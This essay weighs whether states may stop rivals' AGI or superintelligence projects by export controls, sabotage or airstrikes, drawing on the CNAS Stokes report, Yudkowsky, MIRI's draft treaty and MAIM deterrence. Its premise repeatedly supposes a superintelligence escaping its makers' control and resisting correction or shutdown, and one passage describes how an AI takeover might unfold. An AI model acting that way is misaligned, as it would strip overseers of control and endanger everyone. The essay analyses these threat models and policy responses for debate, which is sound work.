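# Stopping other people's AI development by force or pressure: restraint, or a risk imposed on everyone?

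## Abstaining, refusing to trade and using force: the measures in question

A state or company that fears advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can decline to build it. It can also try to stop others from building it, by cutting off their supplies, by sabotage or, at the extreme, by bombing. Those who favour stopping others tend to present it as caution on everyone's behalf. Critics reply that it exposes everyone to a risk of war, and deprives them of any good the technology would have done, without asking them.

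The argument reached the newspapers in September 2026 because of *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Stokes does not forecast when it will come. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists and works through what the United States and China might then do. One of his nine recommendations is to rehearse, on paper, "when and how" Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI.

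Most of the coverage was about bombing. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) ("crazy proposal"), on a German technology site, had a headline saying that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. TechRadar phrased this as an instruction in its headline for Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, treated the report as a proposal that could plausibly lead to severe harm. The headline in Malaysia's The Star, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), was more careful, mainly because it included the word "consider".

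The recommendation asks officials to rehearse a decision, as think tanks often do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of such exercises at the research organisation RAND, in which participants face an invented AI crisis under a simulated national security adviser. Stokes does discuss the military strikes mentioned in headlines, although the report's executive summary does not. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* (Developpez.com, 2026) quotes Stokes, in French, describing strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" might try to sabotage the leader's AGI, and another suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale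 retaliation.

Stokes went somewhat further at an online event in early September. According to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language report whose title opens with the words "extremely reckless", he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. So he includes strikes, with a warning, among the options the government should study. This is a call to prepare the decision, well short of a call to bomb China, but Chinese readers had some reason to take notice.

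William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it the height of recklessness to risk war between two nuclear powers by hitting data centres over what they might do in future. The writer at 华侨网 also objected that technological competition is no ground for war. That second objection answers Stokes only if AGI is just another technology to compete over, which people who fear AGI deny.

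### State A, state B and everyone else

The quarrel between Washington and Beijing brings a lot of other history with it, so a simpler case is useful. Suppose that state B is building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. State A wants the project to stop. The people of all other countries, C for short, have consented neither to B's project nor to anything A may do about it. (Nobody has asked most citizens of A and B either, but their governments at least have a part in the decision.)

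The United States, for which Stokes writes, is an awkward fit for the role of A because it is trying to reach AGI itself and does not want China to get there first. A different A might have given up its own project and want the whole world to do the same. Both could bomb the same building, but only the second could describe the attack as part of a general policy of restraint.

One reason A might want to stop B is the fear that B could lose control of its AI. A system much better than people at planning, research and persuasion might pursue aims that its makers never intended, and they might no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. The damage would spread beyond B. CNAS counts large-scale loss of control among five ways AGI could change the balance of power, so the worry is not limited to people who want to halt the technology. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) argues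 that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. If that is right, A has less reason to trust either B's engineers or its own air force to solve the problem.

The other fear is that B keeps control of the system and uses it to dominate everyone else. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. But Stokes himself thinks that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since its owner would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and might fail. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, includes the argument that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise nuclear arsenals before rivals noticed and stepped in. A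 commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, calls AGI's effect on nuclear deterrence the most important strategic question, ahead of who builds AGI.

If nuclear deterrence holds, A's nuclear arsenal would let it resist a domineering B, so A has less to fear from B's ambitions, though B's mistakes are no less dangerous. Attacking B is also riskier, because B has its own arsenal and can use it to answer an air strike.

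People also have hopes for AI. Faster economic growth is the first of the five mechanisms in CNAS's account, and enthusiasts also expect cures for diseases and relief from poverty. If A stops the project, any cure that people would have received from it is a forgone benefit. The loss is hard to count because nobody can say in advance who would have received the cure, or whether B would have shared it with C. But the death of a patient in C whom the cure would have saved is still a loss, even if nobody can identify that patient.

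### What A can do

A has a range of measures open to it, here roughly in order of force.

| Measure | What A does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back its own models | Keeps its most capable systems from the public | A's companies, and customers who wanted the systems |
| Banning development at home | Forbids anyone on its territory to build superintelligence | A's companies and researchers, and anyone abroad who would have used their work |
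| Declining to sell | Refuses B its own chips, machinery or software | A's exporters, who lose a customer, and B, which must pay more, wait or make its own |
| Pressing third countries not to sell | Leans on suppliers in C to refuse B as well | B, and firms in C that lose trade over someone else's quarrel |
| Sanctions | Penalises B, and often those who deal with B | B's population, including people with no part in the project, and traders in A and C |
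| Covert sabotage | Secretly damages the project | B's developers and whoever else depends on the same systems; many more if B finds out and retaliates |
| Open strikes | Attacks B's facilities with armed force | People in and around the targets; then potentially everyone, if war follows |

Holding back models and banning development at home are forms of abstaining, in which A does not build or deploy the technology but leaves others free to do so. Abstaining has victims, in a sense, because people who need a cure won't get it from A's laboratories if those laboratories never look for it. But B and anyone in C may still look for it.

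Every measure from pressure on third countries downwards is coercive prevention, which means stopping another party's project against its will by penalties, sabotage, force or the threat of them. A may first put pressure on suppliers in C, but its eventual target is B's project. Refusing to sell is harder to classify. A shopkeeper who turns a customer away has not obviously coerced anybody, but that comparison is weak for a state that controls something indispensable.

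Advanced chips are nearly indispensable to AI development. CNAS (2025), a report on the global market for computing power, explains that the current path to breakthrough AI depends on amassing specialised chips in massive data centres. Both trade officials and military planners therefore think about hardware, which A can withhold or attack. The United States began withholding it in earnest in October 2022, when the Biden administration imposed expansive export controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Four years later, a CNAS (2026) digest issued in the same week as the uproar over strikes still presented the question of how, or whether, to restrict that access as open.

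Stokes's recommendations cover much of this range. He wants to keep American technology from aiding Chinese AI, hold the exercise on intervention, maintain diplomatic channels with Beijing, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. Theft does not fit in the table, since it would leave B's project running and add a second one. The approach that Frelinger and Mueller favour, making the American AI ecosystem resilient enough to withstand the transition, does not fit either. Their proposal matters for judging the measures lower in the table, because anyone who says that A has no choice but force must explain why A could not protect itself this way.

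Open strikes are the clearest case of harm to third parties. Hu Xijin (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, answered the CNAS report within days. Hu, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, wrote as a private commentator and not for the government. He argued that China should treat an American strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond against American military bases and American-owned data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States itself. Many of those bases and data centres are in other countries. People living near them belong to C, and on Hu's plan they would be among the first harmed if Washington decided to strike a data centre in China.

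A can also threaten to use any of the last four measures in the table, by warning a supplier in C, announcing sanctions in advance, hinting at sabotage or promising an air strike. If the threat works, B stops and nobody gets hurt. But a threat can do harm even if A never carries it out. In the same article, Hu urges China to pass 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as quickly as possible, a demand he had made before and which a think-tank report gave him a new occasion to repeat. He insists that he does not want war and that firmness is the way to avoid one. Stokes could say something similar about planning for strikes, yet each man's precaution looks like hostility to the other.

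### Prevention, risk and responsibility

Some of the disagreement about A's options comes from distinctions that are older than AI.

Preemptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, as when one army fires on another that is forming up to cross the border. Preventive force is used against a danger that may arise later. It is much harder to justify under the just-war criteria, the traditional tests of when a state may go to war.

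A strike on B's data centres would usually be preventive, because building a machine is not an attack and B may never intend one. However, A might not be able to tell how close B is to AGI. Stokes divides the approach to AGI into phases, including one in which a single state is on the verge of reaching it, but concedes that the phases could blur together if AGI's arrival is neither distinct nor observable. Advocates of early action can take this uncertainty as a reason not to wait. Opponents can equally argue that a state that cannot tell how close its rival is may bomb a project that was years from success or would never have succeeded.

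Risk imposition means exposing people to a chance of harm that they have not accepted. Every driver does this to a small degree, so it cannot always be wrong, and the dispute is over how much risk is tolerable and for what purpose. B imposes a risk on C by building something it may not be able to control, and A imposes one by attacking a nuclear power. If, to use invented figures, B's project has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and a strike certain to stop it has a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the strike looks safer for C. If the strike only halves the danger from the project, C faces a risk of roughly 5.5 per cent with the strike and 5 per cent without it. Even where a strike would lower the total risk to C, it remains a question whether A has the right to make that choice.

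The distinction between doing and allowing harm is between causing a harm and failing to prevent it. If A's missile kills a technician, A has done harm; if A stands by while B's system escapes and kills people, A has allowed it. Many philosophers, and probably most other people, think that doing harm needs the stronger justification. If so, A cannot simply compare the two death tolls. The distinction is harder to apply to forgone benefits. If A wrecks a project that would have produced a cure, it is not obvious whether A has harmed the patients or only failed to help them.

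There are three competing views of A's position. The self-defence view is that a superintelligence project endangers everyone, so stopping it, by force as a last resort, protects C as well as A. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to superintelligence, puts this view in legal form. The deterrence view relies on the threat of intervention. Its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an arrangement in which states don't attempt to gain AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage any attempt. The third view is that A may give up superintelligence for itself, but forcing B to do the same imposes on C a risk of war and a loss of benefits that C never accepted.

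## The case that stopping a superintelligence project is self-defence

Suppose a man in a block of flats is mixing explosives in his kitchen. He means no harm and hopes to sell them to a quarry. A neighbour who breaks down his door and takes the chemicals has used force against someone who attacked nobody, yet few people would call the neighbour the aggressor, because the man was risking the lives of everyone in the building. On the self-defence view, state B is the man in the kitchen and state A is the neighbour.

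1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone on Earth to a serious chance of death.
2. The people outside the project never agreed to run that risk.
3. People may defend themselves and others, by force if nothing less will do, against someone who exposes them to such a danger without their agreement.
4. So A, in stopping the project, removes a risk that B imposed and does not impose one of its own.

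Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is the best-known defender of this view. He thinks a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside an AI until it behaves as its makers want, but nobody can interpret those numbers or predict what the system will do in a new situation. Engineers usually handle such problems by trial and error, but the first serious error with a superintelligence might kill everyone who could correct it.

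The argument can rest on a smaller risk. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's treaty team say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. With eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths.

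### Lawful force and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky put the case to a general audience in *TIME* magazine in March 2023. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to say openly that they would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such projects. On consent, he wrote that if AI development went ahead, the dead would include "children who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong".

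Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he explains why he wants governments to threaten force and private citizens never to use it. He argues that in a well-run country, violence comes from a few known sources whose rules almost anyone can learn. People who pay their taxes, for example, know that the police will leave them alone. He thinks the force behind a ban on superintelligence should likewise be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Would-be builders must be able to find out what would bring an attack and avoid it, so that ideally no force is used.

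Yudkowsky's test case is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. Suppose it steals chips and builds a data centre that no inspector can enter. He argues that the United States and China should tell North Korea that they are terrified, and that they will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. If diplomacy fails, he thinks they should carry out the strike. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear weapon, since it probably knows how that would end. But he would accept the risk rather than let one government break an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

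He wants the warning to be plain because he thinks many wars start when one side fails to see what will make the other fight. One of his examples is Hitler's invasion of Poland in 1939, but it supports his argument less than he thinks. Britain had publicly promised to defend Poland, and the German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, told Hitler that the British were bluffing. Even a clear threat fails if its target does not believe it, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power is easy to disbelieve.

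MIRI's draft treaty turns the idea into rules. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would cap the size of training runs, gather their AI chips into monitored sites and accept inspections. Article XII deals with anyone who defies the ban. Its starting point is Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. Because of the scale and speed of the danger, the drafters add, self-defence may require "pre-emptive" action. (For most such action, "preventive" would be the accurate word.)

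Under the draft treaty, any party may act if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence or imminently intends to, even if the target has not joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, the party must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy hardware and facilities. It must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or topple a government. All parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate. Non-parties have made no such promise, though the draft's enforcement measures are mainly concerned with them.

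The safeguards are uneven. Parties must spare civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves commanders a lot of discretion. Nobody has to approve an attack beforehand, but an Executive Council reviews it afterwards and may call for sanctions if it finds the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed.

That review became weaker between drafts. The earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its council has fifteen states, decides by majority and reports on each attack to a conference of all the parties. Scher and colleagues kept Article XII almost word for word, but dropped the report to the other parties and cut the council to the United States and China. The council can take no initiative unless both agree, so it seems that either could block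 a finding against itself.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, does not change the powers in Article XII. It explains that the draft is meant to avert military conflict by giving frightened states an alternative to attacking. Signatories do not have to enforce the ban against non-signatories themselves, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to enforce it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), whose version under the same title appeared in conference proceedings in July, still concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

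### Private violence

Yudkowsky's main argument against private violence is that it would not work. A ban has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in a city that has no data centres. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the laboratory, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it could no longer use. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would, in his view, only briefly delay everyone's death, whereas closing one coal-fired power station would at least slightly reduce global warming. An attack would also frighten the public and discredit the cause.

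He chose this argument because it should persuade even readers who doubt that people in his movement have morals. But it won't persuade someone who believes he has found the one attack that would work. A fuller argument has to include the rights of the intended victim.

The argument applies to states as well as lone attackers. If wrecking one data centre achieves nothing while the others keep running, an air strike on one would achieve nothing either. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says he meant state force "to preserve a previously successful ban from disruption". His reasoning therefore doesn't support an American strike that removed a Chinese rival but let American companies keep racing to build superintelligence.

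A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agrees that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denies that only states can provide it. The commenter argues that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, its force was legitimate because it upheld norms the king was violating, regardless of its standing as part of the state. States can also be capricious, especially when they make exceptions to their own rules. The commenter concludes that we should not even hope that clear-headed people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

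The history is a fair reason not to treat "state" and "lawful" as synonyms, but it does little to justify a man with a firebomb. Parliament had an army, a public list of grievances and terms the king could have accepted, while the man is accountable to nobody and his next target is unpredictable. The comment is more awkward for governments. If one state bombs another without a treaty or a warning, the attack is a state act but has none of the qualities Yudkowsky asks of lawful force.

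A threat can be unjust even when it is well advertised. A protection racket is predictable, and shopkeepers can avoid the violence by paying. Yudkowsky grants this general point, giving the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of his harvest. So predictability isn't enough to justify a threat. Anyone who calls the threat against B self-defence also has to show that B is wronging people by building the machine.

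### Rights against risk

Some philosophers doubt that a risk wrongs anyone until it turns into harm. If the explosives in the kitchen never go off, they would say, the neighbours may have lost nothing. John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that the neighbours have lost safe options. If someone lays traps across a field, a walker may happen to miss every trap, but he has still lost the option of a safe walk there, and that makes him less free to shape his own life.

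Usually the loss is partial, because the walker can choose another field, but nobody could move away from a superintelligence. Yudkowsky similarly sorts dangerous products by whom they can hurt. If a product endangers only customers who know what they are buying, he would let them decide whether to use it. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, different places can try different laws and people can decide where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he would have countries regulate it by treaty.

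Since even careful driving imposes some risk, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson treats the right not to be exposed to risk as one that other considerations can override. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic roughly qualifies. A pedestrian whom drivers endanger may also drive, and lorries bring her groceries even if she doesn't. Hansson's condition requires that she share in the benefits of traffic, not just that they exceed the harms in total.

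Promising its cures to the whole world would not be enough for B to meet this condition, because C's patients would have no claim on those cures and no say over safety, yet would run the same risk of death as B's president. B would have to offer them much firmer commitments, perhaps a guaranteed share of the benefits and a vote on when to stop. If C joined a common project on such terms, the project might take the same risks without wronging anyone. On Hansson's account, B's project is wrong partly because of its size and partly because of its terms, which B could change.

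### Leaders, engineers and citizens

Even if A has a right not to be exposed to B's risk, we still need to know whom A may harm to enforce it. Jeff McMahan tries to answer that question for self-defence in general with his theory of liability, set out in *Killing in War* (2009) and earlier papers. He holds that a person becomes liable to defensive force by being morally responsible for a threat of unjustified harm, so long as harming him is a necessary and proportionate way to avert it. A person can meet these conditions without being wicked or even careless.

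McMahan's hardest example is the conscientious driver. He keeps his car in good repair and drives with care, but a freak event sends it out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car. McMahan thinks she may, because the driver chose to drive, knowing that cars very occasionally go out of control, and the pedestrian did nothing. If one of them must be harmed by his choice, it should be him.

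Supporters of the self-defence view can therefore answer a builder who sincerely believes his project is safe. B's leaders may have tested their system for years, but the driver also looked after his car. Their sincerity affects how much we should blame them, but it does not make C's people responsible for a danger that B's leaders chose to create.

The MIRI draft is harsher on sincere builders than McMahan is. Article II requires inspectors to assume that any unauthorised training run above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The main limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about four times as many. Few people think DeepSeek-R1 could have killed everyone. The rule makes sense for inspectors because computing power is easier to measure than intentions. But a state that exceeds the limit has not necessarily created a lethal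 threat, and on McMahan's theory only such a threat would make anyone liable.

B's leaders are the easiest people to call liable because they have heard the warnings, have the power to stop, and are taking a far greater risk than any driver. Some of those leading the race acknowledge the danger themselves. Scher and colleagues quote Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and report that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part because others would build it without him.

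That is a poor excuse for adding to the danger, though a better one if B is building mainly out of fear of A. If A runs its own superintelligence project, it is creating the same kind of danger and cannot claim to be a bystander. Article I of the draft requires signatories to give up superintelligence themselves, and without that promise their claim to self-defence would be much weaker.

The engineers' responsibility is harder to judge. Many chose the work freely and know that some of their colleagues fear the worst. But each adds only a little to the danger, and somebody else would take the job, as Yudkowsky says of AI researchers in general. Killing one engineer would therefore avert no harm, and on McMahan's account it would be wrong even if she bears some responsibility. Her responsibility matters if she is inside a data centre whose destruction might avert harm. The electrician on the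 night shift, who may never have heard of the argument, is responsible for very little. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence at humanity's expense. A court, unlike a bomber crew, could ask what each of them knew.

Seth Lazar, in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), makes an objection to McMahan that applies well to the AI industry. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to lethal force, many civilians are liable, but if it takes a lot, many of the people whom a just defender has to kill are not. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that the most relevant hardware firms employ around a million people. A standard low enough to include a sincere junior researcher will probably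 include many of those hardware workers, and perhaps the customers whose subscriptions fund the work.

McMahan does not think ordinary voters and taxpayers are normally liable to attack, since each contributes almost nothing. He makes an exception for civilians who bring about a serious wrong, such as the United Fruit Company executives who pressed for the American-backed coup in Guatemala in 1954. By that reasoning, an AI executive may be more liable than the soldier guarding his data centre. The family across the road is not liable at all, so A cannot justify endangering them by what they have done. It has to argue that far more people will die if it does nothing.

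### If A is wrong about the danger

All this depends on the danger being real, and informed people disagree enormously about how likely it is. Imagine a strike that would halve the risk from B's project but carry a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 90 per cent, the strike removes 45 percentage points of that risk and adds 10 points of risk of nuclear war, while for someone who puts it at 5 per cent, the strike removes only 2.5 points and adds the same 10. The second person would favour the strike only if she thought extinction more than four times as bad as the war.

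Supporters of a ban reply that doubt should count against the builder. If the residents cannot agree whether the chemicals will explode, the man in the kitchen should stop mixing until they can. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that took roughly this position, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Such doubt is a good reason for B to stop, but a weaker reason for A to attack, because A would also be risking other people's lives on a disputed estimate.

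McMahan's theory can even count against A. He describes a householder who has heard that a murderer is on the loose nearby. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, knocks to ask for help, and the householder reasonably mistakes him for the murderer and attacks him. The twin has done nothing to lose his rights, and on McMahan's account the householder becomes liable to defensive force. If B's project was in fact harmless, A is in the householder's position, however careful its intelligence work.

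A's case is stronger on Oberdiek's account. If imposing a risk is itself a wrong, B wronged people even if no disaster would have followed, so A was at least responding to an actual wrong. But it is doubtful that a 10 per cent chance of death justifies as much force as certain death would, particularly against people like the junior researcher.

### States that never signed, and bystanders

Under international law, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a state that stays out can correctly object that this one does not apply to it. Yet the draft would place some of its heaviest burdens on outsiders. In the version in *If Anyone Builds It*, they are barred from owning or operating AI chips that could lead to superintelligence. In both versions, a member leaving the treaty must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it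 can still be attacked afterwards.

The drafters cite as a precedent the UN sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, which came after North Korea had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and North Korea, as a UN member, has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. It has not agreed to carry out the decisions of a council of Washington and Beijing.

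Defenders of the self-defence view can reasonably reply that the duty not to endanger others does not depend on a treaty. A farmer who has signed nothing still may not poison the river. On this reading, the signatories are announcing how they will protect rights that people already have. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat, and an alliance does not need its opponent's signature. But this reply covers only real dangers, so it cannot justify enforcing the exact limit on training against a state that had no part in setting it.

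Force against outsiders may also be unnecessary. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without universal membership, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. If so, A could not claim self-defence without first explaining why those means had failed.

Attacking B could also kill people in C, just as breaking down the kitchen door might set off the explosives. If A bombs B and B hits back at bases in third countries, as Hu Xijin proposed, people there will die because of A's decision, in which they had no more part than in B's. B would be partly to blame for retaliating, but A could see the retaliation coming. Yudkowsky doesn't use B's blame as an excuse, and says openly that some risk of nuclear war is worth running.

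A stronger answer is that A would make C safer overall, so C would agree if asked. But B could say much the same about its cures, and if a guess about what C would accept does not excuse B, it does not excuse A either. The claim that A imposes no risk of its own is therefore false. A may still be right to act, as the neighbour may be right to break down the door, but the other residents have a claim to a say if there is time to ask them.

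The MIRI drafts have moved away from giving them one by dropping a council of fifteen states that could have included some of C. Under a proposal by eva b on the forum LessWrong, C would act for itself. Middle powers, which have little or no control over how superpowers handle the danger, would band together to deter and prevent anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence. Their governments would then have accepted the risk of a confrontation on their own people's behalf, but a nuclear war would also reach countries that had stayed out and not accepted that risk.

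## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban, backed by force if necessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume there is no ban and may never be one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was head of Scale AI, a data company, at the time. They argue that states' fear of each other's AI projects could keep those projects in check, because the prospect of sabotage would deter bids for AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it after a first strike.

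### From fear to sabotage

Suppose B is ahead. If it builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it may soon have weapons that A cannot counter, perhaps including a way to disable A's nuclear forces. B can promise to use its superintelligence peacefully, but A cannot enforce that promise. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia. If B loses control of the superintelligence, A is still in danger, and so are B's own allies. A therefore has a reason to act before B finishes, whichever outcome it expects.

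Hendrycks and Khoja most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. Once B's research runs at machine speed, a lead of a few months, which might not ordinarily matter much, might be enough for B to reach superintelligence while A still depends on human researchers. So their main example of a red line, a development that should bring sabotage, is a huge fleet of AIs doing autonomous research.

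Under the proposed approach, A would begin with espionage, which states already practise. It could then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities and, finally, hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. B could stop or negotiate at each step. If all goes well, A does not escalate far, because B knows what could follow and keeps to projects that A can tolerate. B threatens A in the same way.

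For the threat of sabotage to deter B, A has to be able to see what B is building, and B has to believe that A could and would wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the physical facts currently favour the saboteur. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

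The measures for keeping the arrangement stable follow from these conditions. Governments should tell each other which projects would alarm them and how they might respond. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections and checks on where AI chips are. They should also avoid fortifying their projects in ways that make them look as if they are preparing to defy everyone else.

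Deterrence by sabotage means deliberately leaving some of a country's most valuable projects open to attack. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that states would need security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI, but poor enough for rival governments to look in and interfere. Their research questions include what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

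### Prediction, advice and the "act of war"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say states are already heading toward MAIM, and they do not call for attacks. They argue that superintelligence will bring threats of sabotage whether or not anyone recommends them, and that clear rules would make those threats less dangerous.

In an article for IAPS, Oscar Delaney distinguishes two conclusions that readers had confused. One is that states will hold each other back in this way, and the other is that they should, because it is the safest likely route to superintelligence. He finds both in the original paper, and the proponents' publicity supports this reading. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they set out what the United States "must make clear" to its rivals, and the head of the CAIS Action Fund, the centre's advocacy affiliate, called the paper "a call to action". Advising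 a government to threaten sabotage is different from advising it to attack, but a government that follows the advice must acquire the means to attack and convince others that it will use them.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger claim in the later essay. They are responding to a RAND commentary in which Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr called the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state seeking total dominance is coercing everyone and its rivals are only trying to preserve some balance of power. They conclude that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war".

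If so, A is not starting the conflict when it sabotages B. But the essay's heading for that part applies the phrase "act of war" to building superintelligence, while the argument beneath it is mostly about seeking dominance. A government might build superintelligence in the hope of curing diseases, without seeking to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja could rightly reply that A cannot know B's intentions, but A's ignorance does not make B an aggressor. A has a better complaint about the risk of B losing control of its AI, since that danger does not depend on what B wants. But few people would call creating that risk an act of war, and the complaint repeats the self-defence argument.

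The claim also applies to the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and the company heads they quote in support are American. If a recursion is a bid for dominance, China could already describe American AI development as preparation for war. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may well be right about the norms, but if governments came to accept sabotage, that would not show that B had done anything to deserve it.

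### Would B believe the threat?

Delaney tries to put numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that China would attack American AI effectively enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happened, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

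His figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. That would not always lead to war, but for every three cases in which the pressure worked, there would be two in which a nuclear power had suffered a serious attack and refused to give way.

Some of the doubts come from the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the victim of a nuclear launch can see it coming, knows who did it and can almost certainly hit back. AI research contains no such unmistakable event. B could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war, and could rebuild after an attack. B can also deter the sabotage itself. In 2018 the first Trump administration said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging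 cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by stopping a project beforehand, whereas MAD punishes an attack afterwards and so needs surviving weapons and a known culprit. The prospect of sabotage can discourage a rival even if it would never find out who was responsible. This is a good answer to the problem of identifying culprits, but it makes the nuclear comparison much less reassuring. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that peace between the nuclear powers rested on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Decades without nuclear war are therefore weak evidence about whether MAIM would be stable.

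The RAND commentary raises a simpler problem. B loses its project if it obeys A, and loses no more than that if it defies A and A wrecks the project, so it might as well try.

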